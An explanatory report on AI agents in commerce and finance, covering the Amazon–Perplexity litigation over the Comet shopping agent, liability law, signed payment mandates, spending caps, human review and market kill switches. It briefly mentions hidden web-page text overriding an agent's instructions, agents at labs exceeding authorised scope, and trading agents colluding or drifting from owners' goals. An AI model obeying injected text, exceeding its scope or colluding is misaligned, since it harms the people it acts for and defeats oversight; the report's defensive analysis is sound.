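Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity went ahead and declined to label Comet's requests, which would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Comet hid its identity, put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add an item to an existing delivery. Perplexity answered that customers' login details stayed on their own devices and that Amazon was "more interested in serving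 you ads", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

Both companies had money at stake. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), and an agent doesn't look at adverts. Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites unless those retailers opt out.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

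In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but "without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News. The appeals court put her order on hold within days (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and the injunction never took effect (law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026).

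On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to address whether agents acting for users can lawfully access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

The decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click. Only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person". They concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help. The digital rights group EFF had described the system in the same way in a brief supporting Perplexity. The Californian law defines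 access more broadly, but it still applies to the person responsible, so the claim under that law failed too.

Amazon had relied on an earlier case in which a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place was held liable to Facebook. Ropes & Gray point out that the judges in that case mostly discussed whether the company had permission, and simply assumed that the company itself had accessed Facebook's computers.

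The Ninth Circuit also worried that ordinary shoppers could be held criminally liable. The act carries criminal penalties, so if using Comet on Amazon were unauthorised access, a customer who used it might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had intended this, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade them either. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), they thought customers who had a worse shopping experience would blame the assistant they had chosen to use.

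### What Amazon can still do

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. Claims based on such terms can succeed. LinkedIn failed to use the same anti-hacking law to stop the company hiQ from copying public profiles, but it later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction in a settlement after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

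Nor did the Ninth Circuit order Amazon to serve anyone's agent. A shop that recognises an agent can still block it.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Customers saw a message saying that the agent's continued access broke the Conditions of Use they had agreed to.

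The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was inconsistent with evidence from its own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had cut some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). That decision only lets Amazon try to prove those claims.

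In August the court relied on the contact with Amazon coming from the customer's own browser. Perplexity can no longer rely on that reasoning if Amazon shows that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's. Muse may have the same problem, because it runs on a dedicated virtual machine, presumably one that Meta controls, and the customer's computer may never contact Amazon. Daily Maverick therefore goes too far in concluding that the anti-hacking law is now hard to use against any agent a customer chooses to direct.

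The ruling also leaves customers exposed. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman wonders whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. A shop would be unwise to sue its customers, but it could close their accounts. A firm that orders all its supplies through one account could lose more from a closure than from any single bad purchase.

### Harm to other people

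An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Air Canada made a similar argument when it denied responsibility for its chatbot, and it lost even though no special statute barred the argument.

AB 316 bars a company from arguing that "the agent decided by itself", but it doesn't create a new right to compensation. A claimant still has to prove, for example, that the company was careless. The company can still argue that something else caused the harm, that somebody else was partly to blame or that nobody could have foreseen it. The last argument is close to the one the law forbids, because the company could say that no reasonable developer would have predicted the agent's decision. How much AB 316 changes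 will depend on whether judges accept that as a different argument.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect, and its terms of service can't exclude that liability. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that the claimant would struggle to prove a defect, a court can presume one if she shows it is likely.

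But the directive covers only certain harms to individuals: death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes purely financial loss, as well as property and data used for business. Someone could have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but not over the agent that overspent by $600 or one that ruined a company with bad orders.

### The gap between user and provider

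Users who lose money mostly have to rely on their contract with the provider to recover it. If an agent costs $20 a month and the terms limit the provider's liability to a year's fees, a user could recover at most $240, even if the agent wasted $600,000. In its letter, Amazon complained that Perplexity's terms were similarly one-sided, claiming broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping data secure. Amazon was building a case against a competitor, but terms like these are common in software.

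British consumer law makes a firm responsible to customers for what its agent does, but the firm's contract with the agent's supplier may stop it from recovering its losses. In American courts, a negligence claim against the supplier may also fail, because judges often refuse to award damages for purely financial loss between parties who could have covered it in their contract.

Some people think existing law is good enough. Their best argument is that the user knows what a purchase is for, how much a mistake would cost and when to stop delegating, so the user should have the strongest reason to be careful. Courts have managed to apply old rules about mistake and misleading statements to new software. Detailed rules for agents could also go out of date quickly. The Ninth Circuit's decision depended on whose computer contacted Amazon, and Meta released an agent with a different design five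 weeks later, so a statute built around Comet would already need amending.

The case for specific duties is that users can't fix a fault inside the agent, and often can't see it. If a fault made an agent overpay by $30 for each of 100,000 customers, they would lose $3 million in total, but hardly any of them would sue over $30. The provider might be able to fix the fault for $200,000, but it has little financial reason to if it pays for none of the losses. Competition might push it to act, but only if customers notice the fault. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent got worse prices and were just as satisfied.

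This second argument is stronger for consumers, and for small losses spread across many people, than for large companies, which can test an agent and negotiate over who pays. Lawmakers have struggled to agree on broad rules. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but dropped it in 2025 because agreement was unlikely.

A law imposing a narrower duty might be easier to pass. It could require providers that let customers set a spending limit to enforce that limit and repay anything spent above it. The provider of the camera-buying agent would then owe the customer $600, and no court would need to decide whether software can have authority. The law would not help someone whose agent paid $290 for a camera worth $150, but a law against poor purchases would be hard to write.

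## Evidence on limits, human review and off switches

A spending cap enforced by separate software is the most dependable control on a business's agent, because it limits the loss even when nobody has noticed a fault. A signed payment record can show who authorised a purchase, but the purchase may still be bad. People can check only a small share of an agent's decisions, and they tend to miss rare mistakes. Exchanges can already halt a whole market, but a switch that stops only the AI agents in it is still an idea for study.

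### What a signed payment mandate proves

A bank that receives an ordinary card payment can see the seller and the amount, but not what the customer told her agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, adds the customer's instructions in digitally signed mandates. The customer's device uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the exact contents of the mandate, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody later changes a $300 limit to $900, the check fails.

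The first version of AP2 had three kinds of mandate.

| Mandate | What it records | Who signs or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the agent may buy, the price limit and the expiry date | The customer signs it before the agent shops alone |
| Cart | The exact items, price and delivery terms | The seller signs it to guarantee the offer, and a customer who is present signs it too |
| Payment | That an agent took part, and whether the customer was present | The card network and the bank use it to judge the risk |

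When the customer is away, the agent completes the cart mandate based on the intent mandate, so somebody has to compare the two. Software can easily compare a price with a limit or a date with an expiry date, but it has much more trouble applying a word like "best".

Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026), in *Inside agentic commerce*, give the example of a customer who asks an agent for the best blue pants in her size for under $50. The agent takes "pants" in the British sense and buys blue underwear. The price is under the limit, the colour is right and every signature is valid. She could prevent the mistake by naming one product in the mandate, but then she would have done most of the shopping herself.

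The three work for Mastercard, whose system gives the agent a token that replaces the card number and ties the agent to one user. A bank can cancel the token without replacing the card, so the token can serve as an off switch for a single agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps shops recognise agents. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against the public key of an agent that Visa has approved. Each request also carries the time and a one-time code, so a thief can't copy it and send it again. These checks identify the agent but don't show whether the customer wants the goods.

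Signatures also don't show whether a customer read carefully before pressing "confirm". A hacker who controls the customer's device may be able to produce valid signatures.

Agents make it harder for banks to use their older defences against unusual payments. Reiskind and colleagues point out that a legitimate agent may buy at odd hours, across long distances and many times in a row, just as a fraudster's program does. If a bank relaxes its checks to let such purchases through, it may also miss an agent that has started to buy everything twice. Mastercard's executives leave open who should pay for the blue underwear, and they give no figures on whether tokens reduce disputes. So far, there is better support for using signed mandates as evidence after a purchase than for relying on them to prevent a poor one.

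### Checks before an order reaches the market

Securities firms have had to solve a similar problem for longer. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that send orders to an exchange, or let customers do so through them, to have pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market. The checks must stop orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates.

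A firm needs limits on the total value of orders as well as on each order. Suppose a broker allows a customer's agent $1 million per order and $20 million a day. The agent malfunctions and keeps sending orders of $900,000. Each is within the per-order limit, but the 23rd would bring the day's total to $20.7 million, so the daily limit blocks it.

The rule generally requires the broker to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so neither a customer nor the customer's agent can loosen them to get a trade through.

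The EU's RTS 6, a technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, lists similar checks on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. It also requires a system to switch itself off after a strategy has run a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. Staff who monitor trading must get alerts within five seconds of an event. These duties apply when software decides the details of an order with little or no human involvement, so a firm can't avoid them by using a language model instead of an older program.

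RTS 6 also requires a kill switch that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses.

Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades already made. Suppose an agent buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell $10 million of futures to protect itself against a fall. If someone presses the off switch between the two steps, the firm owns the shares without the protection, and a 3 per cent fall costs it $300,000. Staff who can press the switch therefore need to know what the agent was in the middle of doing and have the authority to finish or reverse it by hand.

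The evidence for hard limits is good by the standards of this subject, though it comes mostly from failures. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of its mistaken order. Knight Capital had set a limit but had not connected it to its orders, even though the American rule was already in force when it failed. Firms choose their own thresholds. A threshold far above normal trading is nearly useless, but one close to normal trading will block good orders on busy days, and staff will be tempted to raise it.

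### Spending rate and time to stop

A firm can estimate how much a faulty agent could cost before it picks a control. If the agent spends r dollars a minute and it takes t minutes to stop it, the possible loss is r × t, unless the agent hits a hard cap C first:

possible loss = the smaller of r × t and C.

The time it takes to stop an agent includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and waiting for the stop to take effect. If an advertising agent begins to waste $40 a minute, the business loses $40 for every minute these steps take.

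| Control | Possible loss at $40 a minute | At $400 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Someone checks after 24 hours | $57,600 | $576,000 |
| Someone checks every hour | $2,400 | $24,000 |
| An alert after 5 minutes, and 10 minutes for someone to respond | $600 | $6,000 |
| A cap of $1,000 a day, with nobody watching | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The alert does better than the cap at the lower speed, but the cap does much better at the higher speed and works even if the person who should respond is asleep. A firm should probably have both, but if it can use only one and its agent can suddenly speed up, it should choose the cap.

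A spending cap has to count money the agent has promised as well as money it has paid. If an agent submits ten $400 orders at once, and the software checks each one before any money has gone out, all ten will pass a $1,000 cap. The software therefore has to set aside $400 as soon as it approves each order. Fifty agents with separate $1,000 caps can still waste $50,000 between them, so the firm also needs a limit on their combined spending.

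The formula works best for advertising and purchasing, where the money spent is roughly the most the firm can lose. In trading, the loss depends on how the price moves after the trade. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of the positions it had built.

Underwriting is the hardest case because an agent's mistakes may go unnoticed until borrowers miss payments. If an agent wrongly approves 50 loans a day, each for $10,000, and the first missed payments come after 60 days, the firm will have made 3,000 bad loans worth $30 million. A cap on daily lending might never be reached, because the number of loans is normal and only their quality is poor. A lender would do better to limit a new agent to a small share of applications until the first repayments are due.

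### Why limits belong outside the agent

An agent can lose track of its instructions, as Summer Yue's did in her inbox, and hidden text on a web page can override them. Neither problem affects a spending cap in the payment system, provided the agent can't change the cap. Such limits matter even for the most expert owners. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that agents at leading laboratories exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, in Anthropic's case after a configuration mistake left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet.

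That mistake also shows that outside limits fail if someone sets them up badly. A firm can easily test a cap by telling the agent to place an order above it and seeing whether the order goes through. It should repeat the test after every change to the software.

Payment companies and regulators could also impose limits. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), an article on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, suggests several measures. Owners might have to register any wallet (a store of money that software can spend from) that an agent controls. The wallet could cap the value or number of payments, or work only for certain purposes. Unusual payments could go to a person for review, and an authority could have the power to refuse service to an agent in an emergency.

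This approach is appealing because authorities can loosen or remove the limits later if fears about agents prove exaggerated. The article calls it "reversible unhobbling", meaning that agents get access to a tool and someone can later take that access away. But an owner could avoid the limits by secretly letting an agent use an ordinary account.

Removing one power at a time can also work inside a firm. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argued for this in TechRadar after the British government rejected a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill. A large organisation runs thousands of models, agents and outside services, he argued, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. He thinks a firm should instead be able to revoke an agent's access to one system without touching the rest. If the agent that buys printer paper starts ordering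 too much, the firm could cancel its payment token and let it keep tracking stock. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the firm has an accurate list of everything each agent can access, and many firms seem not to have a full list of their agents.

### Ten hours of review a day

Suppose an insurer's agent decides 10,000 claims a day, and staff review a random 2 per cent of them at three minutes each. Those 200 claims take ten hours to review, more than one person's eight-hour shift. Reviewing every claim would take 500 hours, or about 63 such shifts.

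A sample of this size finds common faults but usually misses rare ones.

| Wrong decisions among the 10,000 | Average number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |

Even in the last row, about 98 of the 100 wrong decisions go through on the first day. The insurer learns from the sample that it has a problem and then has to search for the other cases. The chances hold only if the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she overlooks half of them, the chance in the last row falls from 87 to 63 per cent.

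It may not be too pessimistic to assume that human reviewers overlook half of an agent's errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading insurance claims is a different task, so the numbers may not carry over. The pattern is still worrying, because reviewers may miss a larger share of an agent's errors as it improves and its errors become rarer.

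Reviewers also tend to accept what the software recommends. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. A firm could ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's, though each review would then take longer.

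Review is expensive too. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent, while the language model made up 20 to 25 per cent. On those figures, halving the oversight would cut those costs by more than a third, so managers will be under pressure to do it. The article's author works for MongoDB, a database company that gains when firms automate more, but his suggestion to put reviewers where they change the outcome is sensible.

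If 100 of the day's claims are unusually large, the insurer's staff could instead use five of the same ten hours to review all of those before payment, and the other five to review a random 100 of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because the agent may have a fault that affects only small claims.

Some experts doubt that reviewing final decisions will be enough. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February meeting of people from banks, technology companies and universities. One member thought errors might become hard to detect as firms use more AI, and firms might then have to monitor the individual parts of a system as it runs instead of its outputs. Members also said that human review becomes harder to sustain as agents move from office work to dealing in markets. The minutes record personal opinions and contain no measurements.

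### Do trading halts calm a market?

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when prices move too far. American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent stops trading until the next day.

The pause is meant to give people time to check the news, correct faulty software and find money to buy. But traders who expect a halt may sell early because they fear being unable to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect. If trading halts at a 7 per cent fall and the index is already down 6 per cent, a fund that needs cash today has a good reason to sell before the halt, and its sales bring the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, shows in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can raise volatility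 and make the price more likely to reach the threshold.

China's experience in January 2016 seems to support them. Its new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, shares fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent within a minute or two. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading. The two thresholds were close together, so anyone who still held shares after the first halt had little time to sell before the second. However, investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the rule may have hastened a fall already under way.

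The American circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and financial firms reported in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group was partly judging its own members' rule, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts.

Pauses in single shares provide better evidence, because researchers can compare paused shares with others that kept trading. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, found that pauses on Nasdaq interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that afterwards prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. A pause may therefore help when prices are plainly wrong, as when Accenture traded at one cent, but may do harm when a fall reflects real news.

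None of this evidence covers markets full of language-model agents. A 15-minute halt would give people time to disconnect a faulty agent, but if nobody did, the agents might read the same news after the halt and resume selling. A halt also has to start in time, and in the crash simulation by Wang and Saxena, the agents sold too gradually after a false report to trigger the trading pause for a single share.

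### The supervisors' warnings

In an April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England rejected a charge by Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank was already running simulations and working with other countries on whether trading agents would behave like a herd.

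Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on 30 June, that agents responding similarly to the same trigger could amplify price swings in markets already under stress, especially if their objectives drift from the ones their owners set. A supervisor therefore has to ask whether anyone can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

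Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), also warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A few days later Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the risks of herding and manipulation by self-learning programs in a speech that the broadcaster CNA reported. He also worried that banks may be unable to tell whether a customer authorised an agent operating in her account. Signed mandates could help banks check this.

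Barr was also concerned that agents acting quickly for ordinary customers could speed up a bank run, even with no fault or fraud involved. Many people leave money in an account because moving it is a nuisance. If a million customers each had an agent that moved $5,000 at the first sign of trouble, a bank could lose $5 billion in deposits before its managers had met.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned in November that agents could move deposits and investments faster and leave less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents.

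These are forecasts of what could happen. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and Business Quarter reports that the FPC considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited. Surveys add little evidence about trading agents. *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, in The Straits Times, reports that a record number of respondents to the Bank's risk survey in September cited AI. CNA reports that 87 per cent of the Federal Reserve's contacts called AI a salient risk, but they pointed to cyberattacks, complex financing and the possibility that a slowdown in AI earnings would set off a broad fall in share prices.

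The officials agree less about new rules. In an article accompanying the FPC's record of its September meeting, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wants testing before and after firms deploy a model, followed by "credible points of intervention", and thinks regulation is the wrong place to start (The National, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, 2026). Hall didn't call for new rules either. Legal 500 reports that he saw nothing new in delegating to an agent, or in the risk that the agent's aims differ from its principal's, and stressed governance, accountability and compliance with current rules. But Breeden said that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that more sophisticated ones may be needed.

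Bailey's order makes sense for rules about how to build a model, because a detailed rule could be out of date within months. It is less persuasive for spending caps and kill switches, which work much the same way whatever software they control.

### A switch for every agent in the market

Breeden's speech raised the question of a control that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) put the idea in its headline. Breeden also asked whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough and whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are exploring herding in simulated markets where AI agents manage portfolios.

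A switch that stops all traders would be a circuit breaker with a new trigger. Stopping only AI agents would be harder, because someone would first have to identify them. European firms already record which algorithm was responsible for an order, but a single order may combine a language model's plan, a trained model's forecast and an order-splitting program. A switch that covered all three would stop most electronic trading, while a firm could avoid one that covered only language models by having its model write a simple program to do the trading.

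Somebody would also have to decide when to press the off switch. In the first minutes of a crash, a supervisor would probably not know whether the cause was faulty AI, a false report or real bad news. If the supervisor waited for proof, the switch could come too late. An automatic trigger would act on price alone, so it would have the same weaknesses as existing circuit breakers. Shares also trade in several countries, so a switch in London might leave the same agents selling in New York. If all the agents restarted at once, they might start selling together again.

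The strongest objection to halting agents is that it removes buyers as well as sellers. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a program that sold 200 shares a second lowered the price by about $2.50. If half of the buyers were agents and the switch turned them off, the same sales by a program that the switch didn't cover would lower the price by about $5. A switch for agents therefore helps when agents do most of the selling and does harm when they do most of the buying. During the Flash Crash, many firms' automatic pauses did this kind of harm by removing buyers.

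Some members at the February meeting doubted whether kill switches were safe at all, according to the Bank of England's minutes, because switching off one system could also block payments across the financial system. In a bank run, an order to stop agents from moving deposits might slow withdrawals, but it would also give customers a new reason to panic when they found that their agents could no longer reach their money.

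Members also warned that agents may act too quickly for people to refer a problem to someone with authority in the usual way. This is a bigger problem for a central switch than for a firm's own cap, because more people have to agree before anyone uses the switch. Some members asked whether AI posed risks that older trading algorithms didn't. Others answered that language models don't always respond in the same way to the same input, which makes it harder to know in advance what a switch would have to stop.

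The FPC wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, according to Business Quarter. One modest safeguard would be to require each firm to limit how fast its agents can sell and to test that the limit works. If 400 agents could each sell only a quarter of their shares every four minutes, the market would have to absorb far fewer shares at once, and no authority would have to identify the cause of a crash while it was happening. Many small firms could still sell at the same time, so a supervisor would have to assess the firms' limits together.

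### Reporting failures and near misses

Supervisors can't set such limits well without knowing how often agents go wrong. The FCA's existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's account of a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, on 19 October 2026. A near miss is an error that could have caused a loss but didn't, for example because a cap blocked it. Rusu called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority. Bailey had argued in September that regulators should learn from the growing number of incidents and near misses.

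Reports of near misses could supply some of the missing evidence. If a firm's limit blocked a mistaken order for $2 billion, for example, the report would show that the limit worked, what kind of error it caught and how large the loss might have been.

Much depends on what counts as "significant". A trading firm's software may reject hundreds of ordinary orders a day, and a regulator that received a report on each would soon stop reading them. But if the threshold is too high, the FCA will hear about few errors that didn't cause a loss. The FCA could require firms to report any blocked action that would have cost more than a set amount, and any smaller error that recurs across many agents.

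The FCA would also need to know how much the agents do. Suppose one bank reports ten near misses in a million payments and another reports two in 10,000. The second bank's rate is 20 times as high, even though it reported fewer near misses. It may also have missed some, since a firm that doesn't monitor its agents has nothing to report. A regulator that punished every disclosure would discourage firms from monitoring, so it would probably get better information if firms could report a near miss without being fined, as long as they fixed the cause.
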